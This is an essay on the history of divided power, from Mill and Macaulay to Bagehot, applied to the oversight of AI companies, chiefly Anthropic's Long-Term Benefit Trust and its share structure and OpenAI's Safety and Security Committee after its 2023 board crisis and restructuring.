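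Macaulay's other reply was that such alliances are unstable. Mill had said on a single page that a king and an aristocracy sharing power would fight until one destroyed the other, and also that they would unite against the people. To make both claims, he needed to show that each was more opposed to the people than to its partner, and he had not done so. Kings and nobles had each often sided with the people against the other. Macaulay argued that when two parties do combine, it soon becomes clear which will gain more, and the other usually changes sides.

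These replies defeat Mill's claim that a mixture "cannot possibly exist", but they are less effective against his argument about clubs. A veto protects the public only if someone who holds it wants to use it. In 1815 the king, Lords and Commons all agreed to a Corn Law that kept out foreign wheat until the domestic price reached 80 shillings a quarter. Landowners dominated both houses, and the law protected their rents while making bread more expensive. Passing it required no conspiracy and very little patronage. But the landowners' shared interest did not protect the law permanently, and a Parliament still full of landowners repealed the Corn Laws in 1846.

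Macaulay's strongest argument was against Mill's remedy. He argued that, on Mill's own assumptions, representatives become an aristocracy as soon as they take their seats, and nothing stops them from extending their terms from one year to ten, much as Parliament had extended its own in 1716. Macaulay thought that fear of resistance and disgrace was the real restraint on representatives. But these fears also restrain kings, though less strongly, so Mill's sharp distinction between elected governments and all others fails.

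Macaulay also disputed Mill's claim that a majority would gain little by oppressing a minority. Mill had reasoned that if the majority is twice as large as the minority, each of its members gets only half the benefit of oppressing one person. Macaulay replied that this depends on who has the money. If 990 men rob ten others who have £10 each, the robbers get about two shillings apiece. If those ten have £100,000 each, the robbers get about £1,000 apiece. Macaulay used this to argue against giving poor men the vote. He thought Mill's principles implied that they would use it for general expropriation, which did not follow when Britain later gave them the vote. The example still shows that a group's shared interest in oppressing others depends on how much there is to take as well as how many people share it.

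Mill eventually answered Macaulay's arguments in a polemic against Sir James Mackintosh, another critic, who had borrowed them. Mill insulted Mackintosh and repeated that rulers act mainly from self-interest. Mill's son thought he should have said that he was writing in favour of parliamentary reform, not writing a scientific treatise. That defence would have kept Mill's practical advice but required him to give up his proof that a balance of powers is impossible.

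### Three reviewers and one opinion: an illustration

Macaulay wrote that the whole question was one of degree. A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much the degree matters. Three reviewers examine an AI model before its release, and any one of them can stop it. Each has a chance *q* = 0.3 of missing a particular danger. For a fraction *c* of the time, the three share a single judgment, perhaps because they have read the same briefing or want the same outcome. In those cases they all miss the danger or all see it, so the chance that they miss it is *q*. The rest of the time they judge independently, and the chance that all three miss it is *q* × *q* × *q*. The overall chance that nobody notices is

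*cq* + (1 − *c*)*q*³.

The last column below gives the result for ten reviewers, with *q*¹⁰ in place of *q*³.

| Fraction of the time they share a judgment (*c*) | Chance that all three miss the danger | Chance that all ten miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.027 | less than 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Three fully independent reviewers all miss the danger about once in 37 cases, but three who always share a judgment are no better than one. Sharing a judgment even a tenth of the time doubles the risk for three reviewers. Adding reviewers can't make up for the overlap, because the risk never falls below *cq*. At *c* = 0.5, seven more reviewers reduce it only from 0.16 to 0.15, while keeping three reviewers and halving the overlap to 0.25 would reduce it to about 0.10.

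The calculation optimistically assumes that any one reviewer can stop the release. If stopping it takes a majority, the chance of failure is 0.22 even when the three reviewers are fully independent. The formula also treats a shared misjudgment as an honest mistake, but reviewers who share an interest, as Mill's clubs did, may all see the danger and decide to say nothing.

An outsider can easily count reviewers, but *c* is much harder to measure. Common membership is one visible clue, and two boards that share most of their directors, as OpenAI's do, provide a weaker check than two separate boards would. Political parties create a less visible link, because they can unite bodies with no members in common.

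### Cabinets and parties

By the middle of the nineteenth century, Britain had openly joined its executive and legislature. In *The English Constitution* (1867), Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, argued that admirers of the constitution's separate powers had missed what made it work, the "nearly complete fusion" of executive and legislative power. The cabinet was in effect a committee of Parliament. The majority in the Commons decided who led the government, ministers sat in Parliament and steered its business, and the cabinet could dissolve the House that had put it in office.

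Blackstone would have seen this as the end of the constitution, but Bagehot admired it. A cabinet with a majority can get the laws and taxes it needs, while an American president and Congress can block each other until the next fixed election. The Commons could also dismiss a cabinet at any time, so its debates mattered and the public had a reason to follow them. Fusion also addresses one of Paine's complaints, because voters can more easily tell whom to blame when one group is plainly in charge.

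The disadvantage is that the Commons restrains a cabinet only when the cabinet has no majority or some of its own supporters turn against it. James Callaghan's government, which the Commons brought down by one vote in March 1979, had already lost its majority. A cabinet with a large, disciplined majority faces its main opposition from people who cannot outvote it.

The American founders had tried to prevent this kind of fusion, and Madison expected officials to defend the powers of their own branch. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that parties soon upset this plan. A senator gains little personally when the Senate becomes more powerful, but usually gains when their party does well. A senator from the president's party therefore has a reason to protect the president, even if doing so weakens the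 Senate.

On this view, the number of real checks changes with elections, even though the number of branches stays the same. The branches compete much as Madison hoped when different parties hold the presidency and Congress, but they tend to cooperate when one party holds both. Pildes made the same case in a 2007 lecture, describing competition between parties rather than branches as the central dynamic of government, according to NYU Law Magazine's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned*.

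Levinson and Pildes suggested giving the minority party more power to oversee the government. Germany already does this to some extent. A quarter of the members of its parliament can force the creation of a committee of inquiry. Unlike Mill's remedy, this gives the power to investigate to people whose interests oppose the government's. An opposition party has selfish reasons to find fault, so its accusations need checking, but it is unlikely to stay silent out of loyalty.

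Party membership only roughly predicts who will act together. The legal scholar Gregory Elinson argues that disagreements within parties also matter, and that a Congress controlled by the president's opponents has yet to mount a sustained defence of its powers. One case Elinson analyses is the impeachment of Donald Trump. Democrats won the House of Representatives in November 2018, but they were divided over impeachment and did not open a formal inquiry until the following September.

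Divisions in the president's own party can have the opposite effect. In July 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, but three Republican senators joined the Democrats to defeat a bill repealing parts of Barack Obama's health care law. As Macaulay would have expected, members of the same party still had different voters to face and different reputations to protect.

Mill's argument is therefore a good reason not to count every separate body as a separate check, but it doesn't show that dividing power always fails. In 1974 Richard Nixon refused to give a prosecutor tapes of his White House conversations. The Supreme Court ordered him to hand them over by eight votes to none, and three of the eight justices were his own appointees. The justices had permanent tenure, and Nixon could not change their salaries. He resigned sixteen days later, when it was clear that many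 members of his own party in Congress would vote to remove him.

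## Appointment and removal: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Company directors rarely have the secure tenure that allowed Nixon's Supreme Court appointees to rule against him. They stand for re-election, often every year, and the chief executive usually has some say in who is nominated.

In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen compared boards by their share of "co-opted" directors, meaning those who had joined after the chief executive took office. They studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American firms of all but the smallest sizes, between 1996 and 2010. On average, a little under half of a board's directors were co-opted. Boards with a higher share were less likely to dismiss a chief executive over poor results. They also paid the chief executive more, without tying the pay more closely to performance, and their companies invested more.

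People usually assess a board by counting its independent directors, meaning those with no job at the company and no significant business with it. Suppose a board has ten members and eight are independent, but six of those eight joined under the current chief executive. The board is 80% independent by the usual count, but only 20% of its members are independent and joined before the chief executive took office. Coles, Daniel and Naveen found that this second percentage was a better predictor of how strictly a board monitored its chief executive than the overall percentage of independent directors.

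A successful chief executive tends to stay longer and outlast more directors, so a co-opted board may be lenient because the company is doing well. To account for this, the three economists controlled for the chief executive's time in office. They also used the stock exchange rules adopted after the Enron scandal, which required some companies to add independent directors regardless of performance. Sitting chief executives could influence those appointments, so the rules also made some boards more co-opted, although they were meant to make boards more independent.

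The measure is of little use for a company whose founder still runs it. Dario Amodei has been Anthropic's chief executive from the start, so every Anthropic director would count as co-opted, including any he had opposed. The independence of such a company's board depends on who actually appointed each director and who can remove them.

### Ben & Jerry's and its parents

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement let the ice cream maker keep its own board. That board was primarily responsible for the social mission and for protecting the brand, while Unilever controlled finance and operations. Unilever could fill only a small minority of the seats, and the other directors chose their own successors. However, Unilever appointed the chief executive after consulting the board.

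The arrangement caused little public conflict for most of its first twenty years. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. A year later its parent company, Unilever, sold the Israeli business to the local licensee, who could keep selling there. The Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever. A federal judge refused to block the sale in August 2022, and they settled that December. During the dispute, the board alleged that Unilever had stopped paying the board's directors.

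The board sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had prevented Ben & Jerry's from speaking publicly in support of Palestinian refugees. In March 2025 it also alleged that Unilever was removing the chief executive, David Stever, because of his commitment to the social mission, and without the consultation required by the merger agreement. Unilever rejected the board's claims.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. That month the new parent limited directors to nine years of service, which made the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors ineligible to continue. Magnum had already said that Mittal no longer met the criteria for the post, citing an audit of the company's charitable foundation. Mittal dismissed the audit as an attempt to discredit her.

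Term limits are reasonable and common on boards, but a parent that imposes one on sitting directors for the first time can choose which of them to remove by setting the number of years. The directors' right to pick their own successors did not protect them, because their parent had found a way to decide who was eligible. They also had authority over the mission but could not appoint the people who ran the business.

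### Class T stock and the first trustees

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) also chooses its own members. Unlike the Ben & Jerry's board, it elects directors of the company it oversees, and those directors can replace the chief executive.

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for its first large investment round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time to have lawyers look for weaknesses in the design and improve it. In 2023 it amended its charter to create the trust's Class T stock and give newer investors their own board seat.

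Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of the lawyers involved, describe the trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a "purpose trust" whose aim is the same as the company's. Trustees must see that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of the people its conduct affects. The trust therefore has no mandate to put safety above everything else, and a trustee who ignored the company's finances would be neglecting part of the job.

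A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue trustees who neglect their duties, so someone else must be able to. Morley and colleagues name the company itself and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. These parties have strong reason to sue trustees who hold the company back too much, but much less reason to sue trustees who never hold it back.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government; Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah and Zach Robinson, who ran charitable organisations; and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. The company thus selected its own first overseers. There were no existing trustees to make the choice, but the company could have asked an outside institution to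 make some of the appointments, as governments and professional bodies do for many regulators and charities.

### Successors, short terms and empty seats

Since then the trustees have elected their own successors. Morley and colleagues write that the trustees must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, and they present this as a form of accountability. Management has no veto, but the right to be consulted can still matter a good deal, because trustees who have to work with a company may be reluctant to pick someone it has just objected to.

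Trustees serve one-year terms so that their peers can reassess them often. The other trustees decide whether to reappoint them, so a trustee who angers the company can stay as long as colleagues remain supportive. This protection weakens if most trustees become comfortable with management, because they can drop a more critical member after a year without giving a reason.

Anthropic stated in July 2026 that the trustees have no financial stake in the company and receive pay only for their time. However, they do some work for the company besides overseeing it. When the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, Anthropic announced that he would also contribute to its economic research.

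The trust is supposed to have five members but has usually had fewer. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 for a government post. Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, joined in June 2025. In January 2026 the trustees appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, as Bahl and Robinson left, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Bernanke joined in July, and Cuéllar had left by the autumn.

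The Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs took one of two empty seats in October, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. He joined Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke, bringing the number of trustees to four. Going by these arrivals and departures, the trust has not been full since December 2023.

Vacancies let fewer trustees control appointments. If a majority of those serving can elect a new trustee, then when only three remain, two of them could fill both empty seats with people who share their outlook. Shah is the only one of the original five still serving, so other trustees, rather than Anthropic's board, chose most of the current trustees.

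The departures have also changed the trust's expertise. Christiano was an AI alignment researcher, and Matheny had worked on risks from advanced technology. Before Stubbs joined, Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, observed that the trust seemed well placed to consider foreign policy and economic disruption, but less so to consider a loss of control over AI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share-sale documents by the blogger thezvi, similarly described it as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Stubbs brings back some technical knowledge, having written about the difficulty of reproducing research done with AI. Generalists can hire experts to advise them, but trustees who cannot judge a technical argument themselves will often hear it first from the company's staff.

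According to Morley and colleagues, trustees may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding a clearly disproportionate expense. By 2024, Anthropic had also committed to share the results of its safety evaluations with the trust and to send it a quarterly report on the company's compliance with its safety policy, including any deficiencies.

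### From one director to a majority

The trust's power to elect members of Anthropic's five-person board grew in stages, from one director to two and then three. Anthropic argued that a young company works best with simple governance and needs stronger checks as its effects on society grow. The delay also gave Anthropic time to correct a structure that nobody had tried before.

In the last stage set out in the charter, the trust would gain the right to elect three of five directors on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The fundraising condition took effect first, giving the trust this right in November 2024.

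The trustees' first appointee, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined the board in May 2024, about eight months later than Anthropic had originally planned. They later added Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix. In April 2026 they appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors "now make up a majority of the Board". By then the trust had been entitled to appoint a majority for about seventeen months.

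The announcement did not identify which directors made up the trust-appointed majority. The board had seven members: Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; Yasmin Razavi, from an investment firm; Kreps; Hastings; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Narasimhan. Anthropic had publicly attributed only the appointments of Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan to the trust, one short of a majority.

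Kingston first assumed that the fourth director chosen by the trust was Liddell, who had joined in February, although the company did not say at the time that the trust had chosen him. Kingston then accepted another explanation as more likely. Under the charter, control of Daniela Amodei's seat passed to the trust in November 2024. The trustees may have left her in it, and Anthropic may have counted her as their choice.

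According to the announcement, Narasimhan's appointment created the majority. Liddell and Amodei therefore cannot both have counted, because the trust would already have had four of the six directors before he arrived. Exactly one of them must have counted toward the four. If it was Liddell, the trust had chosen four outsiders. If it was Amodei, the majority depended on a co-founder and senior executive whom the trustees had not recruited. Their power to replace her gave them some hold over her, but she had obvious reasons to side with management.

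The majority lasted about five weeks. Kreps stepped down on 22 May, leaving three directors on each side, whichever way one counts the disputed seat. The trust still had the right to restore its majority by filling the vacancy, but until it did, its appointees could not outvote management.

### The public offering

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public added another controlling party. In October 2026, the company published its registration statement, which US law requires before such a sale, and revised it in November. The statement sets out five classes of common stock.

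| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, employees and founders | One vote per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| F | A company belonging to seven co-founders | One share with 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a narrow set of issues |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it |

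The table is based on International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Classes T, F and E give their holders influence but no economic rights.

Each co-founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and any four of the seven can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* noted. The founders also own ordinary shares, which will give each of them another 1.6% of the total vote after the sale, according to Financial Express. If all seven vote together, they will have about 61% of the vote on general matters, enough to outvote all public investors combined.

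The trust would elect four of seven directors under the draft that Reuters saw in September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported that the Class F and Class A holders would elect Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and one other person. This would at least settle the earlier ambiguity over whether Daniela Amodei's seat belongs to the stockholders or the trust.

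This arrangement divides power between the founders and the trust. The founders cannot choose a majority of the board, and the trust generally has no vote on stockholder matters other than electing directors. A merger normally needs the approval of both directors and stockholders, so the trust's directors and the founders could each block one. But if the founders and the trustees agree, nobody else at the company has the votes to stop them.

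Nasdaq, where Anthropic planned to list, treats a company as "controlled" when one holder has most of the votes for directors, and exempts it from some independence rules. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. It has used the exemption only for its nominating and corporate governance committee, on which it has put Daniela Amodei, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. The audit and pay committees have only independent directors.

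The company's president may therefore legally help run its nominations because an independent trust holds this power. This matters less than it would elsewhere, because the trust, not the committee, elects the four Class T directors. But such committees usually recommend candidates for the other seats, and often members for the board's other committees. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were Narasimhan and Liddell. An executive who helps recommend that committee's members has some influence over its reviews, even without a vote on the trust.

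Unlike the trustees, the directors they elect can have a financial stake in the company. Hastings, the lead independent director, has 9,410 shares as stock units, and a charitable fund he set up has expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of stock in the offering, Financial Express reported. The fund's gains would go to charity, and most companies pay directors partly in shares, but such pay still gives the people who vote on company decisions a stake in the share price.

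The founders' special share is temporary. If fewer than three founders remain in their company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares without payment. In the September draft, founders' successors also counted towards the three, so founder control might outlast most of the founders. After the redemption, the directors will sit in three groups with three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. On thezvi's reading, the trust will then run Anthropic.

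### How far the power to remove directors reaches

The trust can only elect and remove directors, who can then dismiss the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out that the trust cannot do so itself.

Suppose the trustees want Anthropic to delay a model and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, refuses. The trustees have no vote on the release, so they have to persuade the board. The three directors elected by stockholders support management. If three of the trust's four directors favour a delay and the fourth does not, the motion fails by four votes to three. The trustees can then replace the fourth director with someone who favours the delay, and the motion passes when the board votes again. If Amodei still refuses, the same four directors can appoint a new chief executive.

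The power to appoint and remove directors is considerable, but using it takes time. The trustees need to learn of the problem before the release, agree among themselves and find a replacement director willing to join the board during a public dispute. A board committee with a veto could act in a single meeting. Anthropic has said it does not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions, and that the trust should shape the incentives of the people who make them. The threat of removal can shape those incentives only if directors believe the trustees would carry it out.

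Legal power may also fail against people whom a company cannot easily replace. In 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, then reversed the decision within five days under pressure from investors and from staff who held valuable equity. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* (2024) reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent the weekend after the dismissal assuring worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Investors would welcome that assurance even if it meant that Anthropic's board was unlikely to remove a chief executive at all, but it would be good news for anyone relying on the trust only if it meant that the board would handle a dispute better.

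### Who can overrule the trust

A body that can replace most of a company's directors could do serious harm if it went wrong. Its members might lose interest, fall out or pursue some private cause, and since they choose their own successors, nobody else would correct them. Morley and colleagues defended the stockholders' power to amend the trust as a failsafe against this. They list three ways to make a significant change: the trustees and stockholders can agree on it; the trustees and directors could agree on it before the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board; or a supermajority of stockholders can act without the trustees.

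Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers gave the size of the supermajority in 2023, so outsiders could not assess the failsafe. In 2024 the blog ailabwatch obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and published the figures in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The charter allowed two ways to reach the required vote, and both became harder in November 2025.

| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
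|---|---|---|
| Separate votes | More than half of the founders' voting shares, of the earliest preferred shares and of the other voting preferred shares | 75% of the founders' voting shares, 50% of the earliest preferred shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares |
| Single vote | 75% of all voting power, leaving out the trust's own shares | 85% of all voting power, leaving out the trust's own shares |

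Investors could not simply abolish the trust whenever it cost them money. The first route needed the founders' agreement, and the second could bypass the founders only if nearly everyone else voted together. Israel said in 2024 that Amazon and Google, two of the largest investors, held no voting shares, so they could not take part in either route.

Changing the charter's provisions on the trust also required the votes of 75% of the board, which means six directors on a board of seven. If the trust had elected four of the seven, at least three of its own choices would have had to vote to weaken it, and the trustees could have removed them first. This was strong protection for the charter's provisions, but ailabwatch warned that it might not cover the separate Trust Agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The company also had to notify the trust before anyone transferred shares carrying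 half or more of the voting power, but only five days in advance.

Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog, had argued that the trust might be powerless, but he became less worried as he learned more. In comments on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he wrote that the voting thresholds now seemed "super reasonable". He had also feared that the company's right to enforce the trust was a loophole, until someone told him that it was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. He had not confirmed this, and he still wanted Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement or let a trusted outsider read it. That request seems modest, since a few sentences in such a document can determine whether the rest has any effect.

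The public offering changes who can overrule the trust. thezvi reports, citing the registration statement, that the founders and employees together can do so. News accounts say only that the employees' Class E shares carry votes on a narrow set of issues. Those issues may well include changes to the trust, which would explain why Class E and Class F disappear at the same time.

If thezvi is right, the new arrangement protects the trust well against outside shareholders, who cannot abolish it to raise the share price, but less well against management. At least some of the founders run the company day to day, and the employees work for them. A failsafe is supposed to deal with trustees who have gone astray, but the people who would decide whether they had are now the people the trustees oversee.

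Giving employees this role has some merit. They know more about the company's models than any outside investor does, many of them joined because of its mission, and they might refuse to help the founders get rid of a trust that was doing its job. Requiring their consent is safer than letting four founders decide alone. But employees with large shareholdings lose money when the company holds back a profitable model, and OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive when the board dismissed him.

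Anthropic warned investors that the interests of the trust, the founders' company and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to a UA.News retelling of a CNBC report. Anthropic justifies giving the founders so much power by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true of these seven people, and their pledges to give away 80% of their equity suggest that they are not mainly after money. But this justification relies on trusting the founders, and an oversight body is most useful when the founders turn out not to deserve that trust. Under these rules, it would also be weakest then, because the founders would already have half of what they needed to overrule it.

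### What the trust has done in public

No public decision shows the trust opposing Anthropic's management. The trustees have not announced removing a director, rejecting a candidate the company wanted, or objecting to a model's release. They have appointed directors and trustees, and they advise the company in private.

Anthropic has made some costly choices that a safety-minded trust would probably support. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. But the company presents these as its own decisions. They are some evidence that management takes the company's mission seriously, so the trust may have had little to object to.

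The trust's appointments have caused no visible friction. Daniela Amodei publicly praised the choice of Cuéllar, Narasimhan, Bernanke and Stubbs. Such praise is ordinary courtesy, and trustees who consult the company before choosing a colleague will often choose someone it likes. The appointment of a director or trustee whom management had openly resisted would be better evidence of independence.

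A disagreement might never become public. Trustees who lose confidence in a director can ask them to resign instead of voting to remove them, and both sides would usually prefer that. Kreps announced his departure in May 2026. Nothing suggests that the trustees pushed him out, but the announcement would probably have been much the same if they had.

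## Veto power and shared directors: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They gave little explanation beyond saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Hardly anyone disputed their legal right to dismiss him. The nonprofit controlled the business, and no investor had a vote on the nonprofit's board. By the following Wednesday, the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving.

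The directors could fire Altman, but they did not control the staff, the money or the computers. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal at risk. Microsoft had promised a job to any OpenAI employee who moved there. It also ran the data centres OpenAI relied on and had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, so it could have rebuilt a large part of the company itself.

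The events of that weekend suggest that Microsoft had the power to help steer the venture it was funding, even without a seat on the nonprofit's board. A seat would have given it one vote among seven, but its offer of jobs meant that the directors' votes had almost no effect. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* takes the lack of a seat to mean that Microsoft lacked this power.

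Eighteenth-century writers worried about the independence of judges and members of Parliament, who had salaries and pensions to lose. OpenAI's outside directors had much less at stake personally, but they could lose the organisation and, with it, any influence over how it developed AI. Someone who cares only about a mission is hard to bribe but can still give in to a threat against it. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission, though in the end they did not destroy it.

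The board had also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In March 2024, a law firm hired by the new board concluded that Altman's removal had resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than any concern about safety, and that his conduct had not made it necessary. Altman rejoined the board that month.

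### From an advisory committee to a veto

The new board created the SSC in May 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee would only make recommendations to the full board. Bret Taylor chaired both the committee and the board, and Altman was a member of the committee, so the chief executive was helping to oversee his own decisions. Four months later, Altman left the committee, Zico Kolter took over as chair, and the committee gained the power to delay a release.

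Investors wanted the nonprofit to have less control. According to The Conversation's essay, a group of them put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt unless the company converted to a more conventional business. That December, OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the company, keep a minority stake and run charitable projects in health care, education and science.

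The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, did not accept this plan. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions that they obtained before allowing a different version in October 2025. The coalition still considered the result contrary to the charity's purpose, but a substantial improvement on the December plan. The new version was also acceptable to investors, and two months later the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment.

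### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms that only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors. The Foundation can also remove them, as can the shareholders by a two-thirds vote. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that investors could use this vote against directors who took the mission too seriously.

Shareholders seem unlikely to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If every share carries one vote, the other investors would have needed Microsoft's support to override the Foundation. Shareholders also cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation chooses the replacements. New investment has since diluted these stakes, so the balance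 of votes may change, particularly if OpenAI sells shares to the public.

The mission that must guide directors on safety and security is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. The mission-only rule does not specify what this requires. One director might stop a risky release to protect humanity. Another might allow it on the ground that OpenAI can only influence how AGI turns out if it stays ahead of less careful rivals. The second argument has a basis in the OpenAI Charter, which the company has promised to follow and which includes technical leadership among its principles. In 2023 the staff and the board both appealed to the mission in their dispute with each other.

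The rule also depends on which decisions count as "safety and security". Delaying a model because it deceives users plainly counts. The amount of computing power for safety research, the terms of a military contract and lobbying against a safety law are less clear. The directors may weigh profit as usual in decisions that don't count. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast recorded in November 2025, the host Rob Wiblin pointed out that a committee free to define the phrase could put almost any condition on a release. If management defines it, the committee could have much less to do.

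Under the memorandum, the Foundation and the company are to sign a contract securing the SSC's right of approval, consistent with how the committee worked before the restructuring. A September 2024 board resolution, which OpenAI has not published, set out the committee's earlier authority. The attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract and of any material amendment.

The table compares some of the other conditions with the public evidence.

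| Condition | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Within a year, one more director besides Kolter serves only on the Foundation's board | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge | OpenAI has not published the services agreement |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | The company's own board decides who counts as independent |
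| The company reports publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | No report known |
| Senior company staff are available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter | Neither side has described any meetings |

OpenAI met the condition that is easiest to check, since an outsider needs only a list of directors to see whether a second person sits on one board and not the other. The condition that uses the phrase "reasonably needs" is harder to check because the phrase could justify either two employees or fifty.

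### Eleven directors, nine of them shared

When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. They run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are OpenAI customers. Christiano, who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, joined the Foundation's board on 9 September but not the company's. Over the year the number of shared directors rose from seven to nine, and the number of Foundation-only directors from one to two.

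California's text calls for "at least one current" director to serve only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI had said that a second Foundation director would leave the company's board. Either wording suggests that an existing director would step down from the company's board, which would have left six shared directors out of the original eight. However, "current" may mean anyone in office by the deadline, and even *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page hostile to the company, accepts that Christiano's appointment met the condition. It describes the timing as more like public relations than governance, since the appointment came during an uproar over OpenAI's safety.

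Whatever the motive, Christiano was a serious choice. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who worked on Not For Private Gain's statements, had wondered on the 80,000 Hours podcast whether the new director would be a real expert in AI safety or a "shill". Christiano has spent much of his career on the possibility that advanced AI could escape human control.

Other directors have commercial reasons to want OpenAI to do well. In its September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain (2026) counted six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time as having ties to OpenAI's business or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo, a member of the SSC, runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, D'Angelo and Altman also held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about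 two months after the restructuring.

Such ties do not show how someone will vote. A bank that relies on OpenAI's models has its own reasons for wanting them to be secure. D'Angelo was also one of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, and the only one who stayed on the board. But Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman, and there is no public record of them plainly overruling him since his return.

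### Information and divided loyalty

Sharing directors, as OpenAI does, has practical advantages. A company director sees budgets and product plans, and can question executives who know that the director may one day vote on whether they keep their jobs. A wholly separate Foundation board would depend more on summaries, and if it disagreed with the company's board, executives could follow whichever board suited them.

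However, Kolter and Christiano can already get much of this information as observers on the company's board, so the other nine do not need seats there merely to stay informed. The better argument for shared seats is authority, because observers can ask questions but cannot vote if the answers are unsatisfactory.

Neither position helps much when executives withhold information from the whole board. OpenAI's 2023 directors were at the top of the company, but by Toner's account they learned about ChatGPT from social media.

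Shared seats also make it harder for directors to judge a release on safety alone. Suppose a director approves a sales forecast that assumes a new model will launch in October, then reads three days later, as a member of the SSC, that the model has failed a safety test. The forecast is now legally irrelevant, but the director has already defended it to colleagues and may be a little too ready to believe an engineer who calls the failure a quirk of the test.

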